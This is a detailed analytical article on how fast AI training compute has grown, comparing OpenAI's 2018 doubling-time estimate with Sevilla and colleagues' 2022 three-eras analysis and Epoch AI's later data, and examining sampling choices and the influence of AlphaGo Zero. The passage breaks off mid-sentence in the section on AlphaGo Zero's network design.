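Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month trend no longer held, since nobody had found a system near the trend line. The doubling time of more than two years is much weaker evidence of how fast compute was growing, because it is based on just two systems, and the first may have been exceptional. The next table gives the doubling times from other starting points, using OpenAI's estimates for the systems before GPT-3.

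| From | To | Months | Growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012) | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | about 320,000× | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | GPT-3 | 31 | 2× | 32 months |
| AlexNet (2012) | GPT-3 | 91 | about 630,000× | 4.7 months |
| Google's translation system (2016) | GPT-3 | 44 | 46× | 8.0 months |

Growth looks very fast when the measured period ends with AlphaGo Zero and very slow when it starts there. Without AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time is between 5 and 8 months. The 8-month figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 11 months, because OpenAI's compute estimate for the translation system was very rough.

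### Extending the line to 2025

The 31 months from October 2017 to May 2020 allow 9.1 doublings at 3.4 months each, or growth by a factor of about 550. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the trend predicts 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP for May 2020. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the prediction is about 280 times too high.

Lohn and Musser found a much smaller gap. Their trend line predicted 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release, only 5.5 times the actual figure. They started from a line fitted to many systems instead of from the record. Extended back to October 2017 at the same rate, their line gives only about 36 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times that much.

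This may explain why they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but also that it might already be slowing down. With a 3.4-month doubling time, a factor of 5.5 is a delay of about eight months, so one model that far below the line would not have been strong evidence of a break in the trend.

By 2025 the answer no longer depended on the choice of starting point. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

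| | GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated training compute | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Predicted from AlphaGo Zero | 8.9 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^31 |
| Prediction too high by | about 280× | about 55,000× |
| Predicted from Lohn and Musser's line | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^29 |
| Prediction too high by | 5.5× | about 1,100× |

An error in the Grok 4 estimate could not explain a gap this large. At the cloud prices Lohn and Musser used, a run of 2.8 × 10^31 FLOP would cost about $140 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

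Brockman's forecast was also far off. Five more years of the trend would have increased compute about 200,000-fold, but seven years after he made the forecast, training Grok 4 took only about 3,100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Grok 4's total was about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, close to the 7 million that Carey gave for eighteen years of a simulated brain. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the trend would have passed 7 million in early 2021.

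### Did the trend end, or did OpenAI measure it wrongly?

The failed prediction doesn't show whether growth in compute slowed after 2017. GPT-3 would have fallen short if compute had doubled every 3.4 months until then and slowed afterward, but also if compute had grown more slowly all along and AlphaGo Zero had used an unusually large amount.

In September 2021, Lennart Heim published *Transformative AI and Compute*, which included an interim analysis of 57 systems from a dataset he was building with Jaime Sevilla and others. Heim found that training compute had doubled every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021, and every 18 months before 2012. Only GPT-3, AlphaStar and Google's chatbot Meena had used more training compute than AlphaGo Zero, and on the lowest estimate for AlphaStar, only GPT-3 and Meena had. When Heim restricted the data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, the doubling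 time was 3.6 months.

This appears to show that growth slowed after the period OpenAI measured, but it is hardly an independent check of OpenAI's figure for that period, because Heim's dataset included OpenAI's systems. Of the 57 systems in his dataset, 28 came out after OpenAI's chart ended, which leaves 29. OpenAI's two charts already had about 25 between them, so if Heim used them all, he added only about four systems from before 2018. The result for that period was therefore unlikely to change much.

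Heim cautioned that the dataset was incomplete and its selection criteria were loose. A system could qualify by being an important publication, having many citations or setting a record on a common benchmark. He declined to interpret the trends, and warned against assuming either that the very fast growth would return or that new systems would not use more compute.

Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold in 62 months, doubling every 5.8 months. If the near-standstill that Lyzhov found had continued, it would have grown only about fourfold. With AlphaGo Zero included, the doubling time goes from 3.3 months to 32 and then to 5.8, while without it, the doubling time goes from 4.7 months to 5.8. The second pattern is much simpler and suggests that AlphaGo Zero made OpenAI's estimate of the doubling time too short and Lyzhov's too long. Each of these figures rests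 on just two systems, though, so a real but modest slowdown is still possible. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers a later analysis by Lohn, describes compute for the largest models as growing more slowly in the early 2020s.

Sevilla and colleagues list several possible causes of a slowdown among the largest models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting huge models across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. The shortage came too late to explain why compute had grown so little by May 2020. If companies did keep large models secret, the slowdown was smaller than it appeared.

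OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was a fair description of the fifteen systems it chose, but a poor guide to later growth. Sevilla and colleagues think the main problem was that OpenAI fitted one line to two different groups of models.

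## How was the 2022 dataset built, and what are its three eras?

Sevilla and colleagues found these two groups in a dataset that started in 2021 as a spreadsheet of parameter counts. By February 2022 it contained training-compute estimates for 123 models published since 1952. They fitted three trends to it: one for all models before 2010, one for most models after that, and one for a small group of much larger models that appeared in late 2015.

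### From parameters to compute

Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos described the project in a 2021 forum post, *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, when they had just over 100 entries and were looking for help. They counted parameters because the number is easy to find or work out from a paper. They admitted that parameter count was "hardly the most important metric" and also wanted to understand training compute better.

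One reader replied that parameters mean different things in different models and suggested plotting FLOP instead. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few parts of the network (the "experts") process any one input, so most of the parameters aren't used for that input. Google's Switch model of January 2021 has more than a trillion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but Epoch AI now estimates that Switch took only about a quarter as much compute to train.

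In June 2021 Sevilla and Villalobos published a fuller version with Juan Felipe Cerón, *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which covered 139 systems. They offered readers $5 for each mistake found or system added, up to $600 in total. Girish Sastry, who had co-written OpenAI's 2019 addendum, advised them at the start.

They estimated by eye that model size had doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some time between 2016 and 2018. They saw no jump in 2011 or 2012, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took off. Language models then started growing much faster. Their estimate of the new doubling time was rough. The post gives it as 4 to 8 months in one place and 3 to 5 months in another.

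The doubling time of training compute, by contrast, dropped to under six months around 2010, while model size apparently kept its old pace for another six to eight years. If both findings are right, most of the extra compute in those years went into more operations per parameter. Researchers could do that by training on more examples, going through the data more often, or applying the same parameters at more places in an image. Compute grew about 4.3-fold a year and model size about 1.5-fold, so operations per parameter must have grown nearly threefold a year, though this figure is rough because the two trends come from different samples.

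In July 2021 Sevilla invited volunteers to help, calling the work a good first project for people interested in machine learning. They had to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter the data in a spreadsheet. By September the group had enough compute estimates for Heim's interim analysis of 57 systems. The group also merged three existing lists into the dataset: the Akronomicon, which ranked very large models; AI Tracker; and Computer Progress, an MIT project.

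### The authors and Epoch AI

The paper came out two months before Epoch AI was founded in April 2022, the date given in Epoch's impact report for that year. Epoch announced itself on 23 June, according to the EA Forum's *Epoch AI* page. All six of the paper's authors were among its seven founders. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists Sevilla as director, Tamay Besiroglu as associate director, Villalobos and Anson Ho as staff researchers, Marius Hobbhahn as research fellow and Lennart Heim as strategy specialist. The seventh founder, Edu Roldán, was a software engineer.

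Most of them also had other posts. On a July 2022 paper, only Villalobos and Ho gave Epoch as their sole affiliation. Sevilla was also at the University of Aberdeen, Besiroglu at MIT, Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Hobbhahn at the University of Tübingen. By the time of the impact report, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time posts, and had received $1.96 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

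### Which models qualified

Sevilla and colleagues call the models in their dataset milestone models. They looked for candidates in literature reviews, histories of the field, earlier datasets, the most cited papers of leading conferences and Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark results. Every model had to meet three conditions:

- It had a component that learned.
- Its paper reported experimental results.
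- It advanced the state of the art, meaning the best performance so far on some task.

It also had to be notable in at least one of four ways:

- Its paper had more than 1,000 citations.
- It was historically important.
- It made an important advance in the state of the art.
- Someone had deployed it in a notable setting, such as Microsoft's search engine Bing.

If several papers described the same system, they kept the most influential one.

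Both lists include an advance in the state of the art, and the two entries differ only in the word "important". A model with no citations could therefore qualify if the compilers thought its results were important enough.

Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement to choose models from 2020 onwards, because recent papers had not had time to collect citations. This is a weakness because the points at either end of a regression line have the most influence on its slope, and they chose all the points at the recent end subjectively.

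Soon after the paper came out, a reader objected that a slightly different sample could lead to "wildly divergent conclusions". Sevilla replied that listing every milestone model wasn't feasible, and that changing the exclusions had made no significant difference. This only partly answers the objection, because changing the exclusions doesn't test the effect of models that nobody had entered in the dataset.

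### Outliers and errors

Before fitting any trends, Sevilla and colleagues removed models with unusually low compute. They compared each model with others published at about the same time:

Z = (log compute of the model − mean log compute of its contemporaries) / standard deviation of the contemporaries

They excluded a model if Z was below −2, which removed five of the 123 and left 118. They chose this threshold to match the points they had already judged by eye to be outliers. They defined a contemporary as a model from within 1.5 years in the description of the method, but within two years in the table of definitions. They used a similar score, with a threshold of 0.76, to separate large-scale models from regular-scale ones.

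Many of the excluded models came from fairly new areas of research, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. Such systems can need little compute. Epoch AI currently estimates that Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, used 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP, about a seventh of what AlexNet used in 2012.

Sevilla and colleagues kept the models with unusually high compute because they were interested in work that pushed the limits. Removing only low points can bias the trend. If most of the excluded models were recent, their removal makes the line slightly steeper and the doubling time slightly shorter. The effect is probably small, since only five models out of 123 were excluded.

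The compute estimates needed a lot of guesswork. When a paper did not name its hardware, the compilers often guessed the GPU from the year of publication. They also often assumed a utilisation of 10%, well below the figures that OpenAI had used and that their own guide suggests. If utilisation was actually about 30%, those estimates are about three times too low, but this changes the estimated growth rate only if the error was more common in some periods than in others.

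The random factor between ½ and 2 in their bootstrap was meant to allow for such errors. That range now looks too narrow, since Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 even for estimates it labels "confident".

A wider range would not have changed the confidence intervals much, because the training compute of models from the same period differs by far more than a factor of 3. Epoch AI's current list gives the date 26 September 2016 for both Google's production translation system (6.6 × 10^21 FLOP) and a small research language model called Pointer Sentinel-LSTM (7.5 × 10^15 FLOP), though the first used almost 900,000 times as much compute. Most of the uncertainty in the doubling times therefore comes from which models are in the sample.

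### The three eras

Sevilla and colleagues named three eras after the trends they found.

| Era | Period of the trend | Models in the fit | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre Deep Learning Era | 1952 to 2010 | 19, all models | 21.3 months |
| Deep Learning Era | 2010 to 2022 | 72 regular-scale models | 5.7 months |
| Large-Scale Era | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 9.9 months |

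The trend before 2010 is close to Moore's law, but the dataset has only about one model for every three years of that period. The ten models from this period that set a record for training compute give a similar doubling time of 19.9 months, with a 95% interval from 14.4 to 30.4 months.

The interval for the regular-scale models is much narrower. Their doubling time is still 5.7 months when counted from AlexNet instead of from 2010, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.8 months. This doesn't overlap with the large-scale models' interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months, which supports the finding that compute grew more slowly among the largest models.

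The names of the eras are slightly misleading, because they suggest that each trend ended when the next began. Pre-deep-learning growth did give way to faster growth around 2010, but the Deep Learning trend continued after 2015. In the Large-Scale Era, regular-scale models follow that trend to 2022, and large-scale models form a separate line above it.

For example, DETR, a model from May 2020 that finds objects in images, took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to train. GPT-3 came out two days later and took nearly 800 times as much, so a single trend line through the middle of the data would fit neither model well.

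According to Sevilla and colleagues, large corporations ran the large-scale projects and paid for much bigger training runs than earlier trends would have predicted. In the paper's abstract, they write that large-scale models need 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, but in their online summary they put the gap at 100 to 1,000 times.

The gap also shrinks over time, because regular-scale compute grew by 0.63 OOMs a year and large-scale compute by only 0.36. The lines therefore approach each other by about 0.27 OOMs a year. If large-scale models started 100 times above the others in late 2015, the lines would meet in early 2023; if they started 1,000 times above, the lines would meet in late 2026. A tenfold gap would have closed by mid-2019, well before the data end, so tenfold is too small for the gap at the start of the large-scale trend.

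Sevilla and colleagues also write that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Neither trend produces that much growth, since doubling every 5.7 months for twelve years multiplies compute by only about 40 million. The larger figure makes sense only as a comparison between small models from 2010 and the largest from 2022. For example, a simple image network from May 2010 took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP, about 3 billion times less than the 10^24 FLOP of the largest models in early 2022. That comparison includes the jump from ordinary to corporate budgets as well as the growth within each trend.

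Sevilla and colleagues called the division into three eras one of the "more speculative" parts of their work. They were more confident that compute was growing more slowly than OpenAI had reported.

### Vision, language and games

They also fitted separate trends for different kinds of task.

| Domain | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 |
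| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 |

The "other" group combines areas with fewer than ten models each, including speech, robotics, driving and recommender systems. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that training compute in vision, language and this mixed group had grown at about the same rate as in the whole dataset.

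Training compute may have grown somewhat faster for language models than for vision models, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. The four groups total 93 models, the same number as all models since AlexNet, so these fits seem to combine regular-scale and large-scale models. Several of the largest recent models, including GPT-3, are language models. They would raise the end of the language line and shorten its doubling time, even if regular-scale language models were growing no faster than regular-scale vision models.

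For games, the interval is too wide to show a clear trend. Sevilla and colleagues thought the sample might be too small, or that Go, poker and StarCraft might be too different to share a trend line. They also suggested that researchers had not tried to scale up game-playing systems as steadily as those in other areas. The group includes both expensive corporate projects and much more modest ones.

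### Figures that do not match

The paper gives the doubling time for the period before 2010 as about 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the main table and 18 in the conclusion. The 20 is 21.3 rounded, and the 18 probably comes from the rounded slope in the table.

Over 58 years, an 18-month doubling time produces about 64 times as much growth as one of 21.3 months. The endpoints support the table, since compute rose from roughly 3 × 10^4 FLOP in the early 1950s to 3.5 × 10^14 for the image network of 2010, which is about 33 doublings, or one every 21 months.

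The sample size varies too. Sevilla and colleagues started with 123 models and removed five outliers, leaving 118. Elsewhere they give the total as 121, and one chart marks seven low-compute outliers instead of five. The three groups in the main table add up to only 107. The number of large-scale models is 16 in that table, 19 in a comparison with OpenAI's analysis and 20 in a test of the threshold.

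These mismatches seem to come from updating some parts of the paper and not others. They have little effect on the findings. The doubling time is 9.9 months with 16 large-scale models, 10.7 months with 19 and 10.3 months with 20.

### Which way the sample is biased

Sevilla and colleagues listed several biases in their selection. Most entries came from academic papers, because companies publish less about their commercial systems and some papers leave out details such as training time. Nearly all the papers were in English, but the authors did not consider this a serious problem because most notable research is in English too. The 2021 spreadsheet also favoured large models built to test the limits of size, and systems that its compilers "personally found interesting or impressive".

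They then considered how a much larger dataset, of say a thousand models, would change the results. It would include more papers with few citations, which usually describe experiments that used less compute. If these papers were spread evenly over time, every trend line would move down but keep its slope. But obscure papers from recent decades are easier to find than those from the 1960s, so the extra low points would cluster towards the end of the period before 2010, making that line flatter and its doubling time slightly longer.

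For the years since 2010, they expected the opposite. Large-scale models have the longer doubling time, so adding more small experiments should shorten the average doubling time. By the same reasoning, their preference for notable models, which tend to be large and recent, had made their estimated doubling times too long.

This part of the argument is less convincing because it leaves out the gap between the two groups. There were no large-scale models before 2015, so adding them raises the recent end of a line through all models and makes growth look faster. Their slower growth has the opposite effect. The two effects seem to cancel out in the paper's data, where the doubling time since AlexNet is 5.7 months with or without the large-scale models.

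### From a paper to a database

The dataset kept growing after the paper came out. In July 2022 the same six authors returned to parameter counts, and Epoch AI put the number of models with a known size at 237. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that language models grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018 and by another five in the next four years. This confirmed the acceleration estimated by eye in the 2021 post.

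The number of compute estimates for notable models (Epoch AI's current term) since 2010 more than quadrupled. The 2022 and 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, and the newest come from its current page on the trend, where the latest model dates from September 2025.

| Data up to | Compute estimates since 2010 | Growth per year | Confidence interval | Doubling time |
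| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | 98 | 4.4× | 3.8× to 5.3× (95%) | 5.6 months |
| May 2024 | 333 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× (90%) | 5.9 months |
| September 2025 | 428 | 4.7× | 4.3× to 5.2× (90%) | 5.4 months |

The headline on the current page still gives 4.4× a year, although the regression below it gives 4.7×. Epoch AI may have updated the calculation without changing the headline.

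Many of the new entries are older models that the 2022 paper missed. About 250 of the 428 came out before mid-February 2022, so the database now has roughly two and a half times as many models from the period the paper covered. These older models include many small language models from universities, the kind of cheap experiment that Sevilla and colleagues had said was missing.

With more than four times as many models, the overall doubling time has stayed between 5.4 and 5.9 months. The larger sample did not clearly shorten it, as the authors had expected, but the data also cover more years, so this is not a clean test of their prediction.

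Epoch AI has also changed its rules for inclusion. Its full database has more than 3,000 models, and it now counts a model as notable if it had over a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to develop, as well as for its citations, results or historical importance. The cost rule could make the fitted line steeper, because it mostly adds recent models with high compute. Expensive models usually take a lot of compute, and few models from the early 2010s can have cost anywhere near $1 million. AlexNet's developers, for example, trained it on two graphics cards.

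## Why did the 2018 and 2022 analyses give different doubling times?

The two analyses give different doubling times mainly because the later one covers four more years. When Sevilla and colleagues cut their dataset off where OpenAI's chart ends, they got almost the same doubling time as OpenAI. In an appendix, they note that their analysis includes more models than OpenAI's, covers a longer period and separates large-scale models from the rest. They argue that either the longer period or the separate trend for large-scale models is enough to explain the gap between 3.4 and 5.7 months.

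The table gives their doubling times in months, with the 95% interval and the number of models. The large-scale row starts in September 2015 with AlphaGo Fan, the first version of DeepMind's Go program.

| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2), 31 models | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1), 62 models | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8), 93 models |
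| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8), 24 models | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0), 47 models | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8), 72 models |
| Large-scale | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5), 7 models | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6), 15 models | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2), 19 models |

### OpenAI's period with twice as many models

The 2022 dataset has 31 models from the period OpenAI studied, about twice as many as OpenAI's 15. They give a doubling time of 3.7 months, and OpenAI's 3.4 is well inside the interval for that estimate. Heim's interim dataset had given 3.6 months for the same period. Doubling the number of models therefore changed the estimate by only 0.3 months, while the gap to explain is 2.3 months.

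Like Heim's dataset, this one overlaps with OpenAI's. If its 31 systems include all fifteen of OpenAI's, only sixteen are new. Still, adding those sixteen didn't change the slope, though it easily could have.

In their main text, Sevilla and colleagues partly attribute the gap to OpenAI's small sample, but their own comparison doesn't support this explanation. A small sample does make the estimate less precise. Even with 31 models, their interval extends to 6.2 months, so it includes the 5.7 months they found for the whole period. OpenAI gave no interval for its 3.4 months, but with half as many models, the interval would probably have been at least as wide.

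The paper's appendix text mistakenly dates the end of OpenAI's period, marked by AlphaZero, to December 2018, while the table correctly gives December 2017. OpenAI published its analysis in May 2018, and the paper's reference list dates the AlphaZero preprint to December 2017. The fitted line confirms the 2017 date, since it rises from 10^16 to 10^21 FLOP, which takes about 61 months at the published rate. If the period had ended a year later, the same rise would have given a doubling time of 4.5 months.

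The published table also gives December 2017 as the start of the whole-period row for large-scale models. But at 10.7 months per doubling, the growth listed in that row would take 77 months, so the period must start in September 2015.

### Is either difference enough on its own?

The longer period is enough. Without separating any models, extending the data to February 2022 raises the doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months.

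Separating out the large-scale models explains only part of the difference. Within OpenAI's period, it raises the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, compared with 5.7 months for the whole period. The growth rate falls from 0.98 to 0.80 orders of magnitude a year, about half of the way to the whole-period rate of 0.63. The interval for the 24 remaining models includes both 5.7 months and OpenAI's 3.4.

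Separating the large-scale models from the rest makes no difference over the whole period. It matters in OpenAI's period because all seven large-scale models came out in the last 27 months of that period, so including them makes the trend line steeper.

### One trend or two?

Sevilla and colleagues offer two ways to read their table. In one, all models follow a single trend that slowed after 2017. The doubling time rose from 3.7 to 4.5 months, so annual growth fell from about 9.5-fold to 6.4-fold. On this reading, OpenAI measured only the faster period, while the 2022 analysis combined both periods.

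On the two-trend interpretation, large-scale models split off from the main trend in late 2015. Training compute for regular-scale models kept growing at about the same rate, doubling every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after. OpenAI drew one line through both groups, so its slope matched neither. But the large-scale trend was only about two years old when OpenAI's chart ended, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that earlier analyses could not have distinguished the two trends.

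The slowdown in the single-trend reading may not be real, because the doubling time estimated for each part of the period lies inside the interval for the other, and both intervals include 5.7 months. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with more than three times as many models, it found that no trend with a break fit notable models as a whole reliably better than a single exponential.

Sevilla and colleagues said they "currently favor" the two-trend reading because it seemed to predict developments after 2017 better and because they thought a drastic change in funding explained the large-scale models.

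### Does the two-trend reading predict better?

Sevilla and colleagues support the first reason by citing Lyzhov's finding that OpenAI's trend did not continue after 2017. This is evidence against the expectation that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months. It is weaker evidence against the single-trend reading, because that reading already includes a slowdown.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also judged the large-scale trend by the same data used to fit it. A fairer test would extend the lines fitted to data up to December 2017 out to February 2022 and compare them with the lines fitted to the later models. The paper does not report this test, but the table shows the results, calculated from the published figures.

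| Models | Doubling time up to December 2017 | Extended to February 2022 | Later models' line in February 2022 | Prediction too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.7 months | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^23 FLOP | about 120× |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months | 2 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 | about 7× to 20× |
| Large-scale | 3.0 months | 3 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^23 | about 50,000× |

The regular-scale prediction is a range because the published figures don't quite agree. The paper puts the end of the regular-scale trend line at 10^20 FLOP, but growth at the published rate from the published starting point would reach nearly 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

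The regular-scale line does much better than the line through all models, which supports half of the two-trend reading, but the large-scale line does far worse than either. Large-scale compute doubled every 3.0 months before 2018, even faster than OpenAI's trend, and every 8.7 months afterwards. The intervals for these two estimates don't overlap. If large-scale models form a separate trend, it slowed sharply at the same time as the slowdown it was supposed to explain. Much of this depends on the AlphaGo systems.

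The trend also did poorly at predicting models released after the paper came out. Sevilla and colleagues' main estimate for large-scale models was a doubling time of 9.9 months, with the line reaching 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. Extended at that rate, the line reaches about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and 4 × 10^24 in December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra was released. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10^25, about 10 and 13 times the predicted amounts. Some of that gap is expected, because the line describes a typical large-scale model and these two were among the largest of their time. But with the same doubling time and a starting point of about 10^24 FLOP, the largest model of early 2022, the predictions would still be 8 and 11 times too low.

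### Did funding change?

The second reason is more plausible but hard to test. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimated training costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. They suggest media attention might have justified spending so much on the game-playing systems, while OpenAI could earn back some of GPT-3's cost by selling access to it.

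These figures fit a jump in spending around 2017 better than a lasting change, since the costs fall over time. They are also sensitive to the price of chips. If Carey's guess at Google's internal cost is right, AlphaGo Zero cost about $3.5 million, less than GPT-3.

Cheaper models from the same years make the link between corporate budgets and large-scale training less clear. Epoch AI's list of training costs puts Google's translation system of September 2016 at $200,000 in 2023 dollars. The system used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the 4 × 10^21 at which the large-scale line begins. A university group with a good grant could have paid for that, so reaching the large-scale trend in 2016 didn't require a huge corporate budget. Large companies also worked on inexpensive models. An image network that Google Research helped develop in 2017, listed as JFT, cost about $20,000.

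Later cost studies give some support to the idea of a jump. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis found that the cost of large-scale systems had grown by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since September 2015, compared with 0.49 for all systems since 2009. The slower growth among large-scale systems would make sense if a few companies suddenly spent much more and the rest then caught up, but also if the earliest large-scale models were unusually expensive one-off projects.

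Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found faster growth. They studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by compute when released, and estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. But they left out everything published before October 2015, which they took as the start of the Large-Scale Era, so their data can't show whether spending jumped when that era began.

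More seriously, none of these costs is independent of the compute estimates. Analysts mostly calculate cost by multiplying a run's compute or chip-hours by a price, so at the same prices a model with 100 times as much compute will look roughly 100 times as expensive. The jump in cost is therefore largely the jump in compute expressed in dollars. Company budgets or internal decisions would be better evidence, but Sevilla and colleagues didn't have them. They admit in their appendix on funding that without inside knowledge it is hard to tell whether these projects were a different category or a continuation of the old trend.

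### Why is growth over the whole period slower than in both parts?

Neither reading explains why the table's doubling time for all models is 3.7 months before the end of 2017 and 4.5 months after, but 5.7 months for the whole period. An average for the whole period would fall between 3.7 and 4.5 months.

It can happen here because the two fitted lines don't meet. The next table shows their values in December 2017. The drops are again calculated from the published table.

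| Models | Earlier line ends at | Later line starts at | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 × 10^21 FLOP | 5 × 10^19 FLOP | 20× |
| Regular-scale | 1 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^19 | 5× to 14× |
| Large-scale | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^22 | 30× |

For all models, compute rises by 5.0 orders of magnitude (OOMs) along the earlier line and 3.3 along the later one. A total rise of 8.3 OOMs over 112 months would give a doubling time of 4.1 months. But the later line starts 1.3 OOMs below the end of the earlier one, so compute rises by only 7.0 OOMs from the start of the earlier line to the end of the later one, which gives a doubling time of 4.8 months.

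A regression over the whole period gives an even flatter line, because it depends on all the models and not just on the endpoints. Its slope is a weighted average of the slopes within the two parts of the period and the slope between the centres of the two groups of models. The middle of the earlier line is at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the middle of the later line, 56 months on, is at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Between these two points, compute doubles every 5.9 months, which is a slope of 0.61 OOMs a year.

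The slope between the centres counts for the most because the groups are far apart in time. If the models were spread evenly over each part of the period, it would get about three quarters of the weight:

0.11 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.74 × 0.61 ≈ 0.68 OOMs a year

This gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, fairly close to the published 5.7. The remaining difference probably comes from rounding and from models that aren't evenly spread.

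Without the large-scale models, the overall doubling time is still longer than in either part. Regular-scale compute doubles every 4.5 months in the earlier part and every 4.2 in the later part, but every 5.7 months overall. The same calculation gives 5.6 months. A separate large-scale trend therefore can't fully explain the drop. Large-scale models show the same pattern, with doubling times of 3.0 and 8.7 months in the two parts and 10.7 overall, although the samples don't match exactly (the two parts have 7 and 15 models, or 22 in total, but the overall sample has 19).

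### What the drop suggests about the sample

The twentyfold drop between the trend lines in December 2017 reflects a change in which models were in the sample, not a sudden cut in developers' training compute, and chance may have played a part. The scatter of the models around each line implies that the gap between the lines has a standard error of roughly 0.6 OOMs, again assuming that the models are evenly spread. The drop for all models is 1.3 OOMs, about twice the standard error, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. For regular-scale models, a fivefold drop could easily arise by chance, though a fourteenfold drop would be more surprising.

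The compilers also covered the later years more thoroughly, with about six models a year before December 2017 and fifteen a year after. Broader coverage of a year's research usually adds models that used less compute, which would pull the later line down. Large-scale models make up nearly the same share of both groups (23% and 24%), so a lower share in the later group doesn't explain the difference. But in the earlier group they all come near the end, where they have the most effect on the slope.

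The compilers' subjective choice of models from 2020 onwards could also have contributed. If they favoured large models in those years, the later line would be too high at its end. A regression line pivots around the centre of its data, so raising its end lowers its start, which would make the drop bigger.

Much of the drop seems to depend on where Sevilla and colleagues divided the data. Another of their tables starts in 2010 and divides the data at the beginning of 2016. For all models, it gives a doubling time of 5.3 months before the division and 6.7 months after, compared with the published 5.6 months for the whole period. The earlier trend line ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. If the later line includes all models, it starts about three times higher, at 10^19 FLOP. If it includes only regular-scale models, it starts where the earlier line ended, at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and has a doubling time of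 5.9 months.

This is better evidence that the regular-scale trend continued than either reason Sevilla and colleagues gave. It also suggests that unusually many models in 2016 and 2017 were trained with large amounts of compute. Dividing the data in December 2017 puts those models at the end of the earlier line and makes it steeper, while dividing the data in early 2016 puts them near the start of the later line and makes it flatter.

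Some of these models were probably in the regular-scale group. Sevilla and colleagues list thirteen that could reasonably fall on either side of their threshold, including Neural Architecture Search from 2016 and Libratus, a poker program from 2017. Counting such models as regular-scale would raise the end of the earlier regular-scale line, which may be why its doubling time is 4.5 months rather than closer to six.

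The overall doubling time has also stayed between five and six months as Epoch AI's database has grown. The shorter doubling times on either side of December 2017 are therefore more likely due to the sample and the choice of dates than to a real burst of growth.

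## How much do the estimates depend on the AlphaGo systems?

Two of DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have a large effect on trends for the biggest models and almost none on the trend for all models. The size of the effect also depends on what counts as training. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP including the games it played against itself, but only about 6.5 × 10^20 without them. Epoch AI now lists the lower figure, although it used a far higher one in its 2024 analyses.

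### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no human games. The program began with random parameters and played against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, each following a promising line of play and using the network to evaluate the final position. DeepMind then trained the network to predict, without any search, which moves the search had favoured and who had won the game. The improved network played better games, which became the next training data. After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a version from earlier in 2017, by 89 games to 11.

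Generating a position in these games took about 1,600 forward passes through the network, while learning from it once took about as much compute as three forward passes.

The totals follow from the design of the network. It had 40 blocks of two layers each, and each layer applied 256 filters, three points wide and three high, to 256 channels of data at all 361 points of the board:

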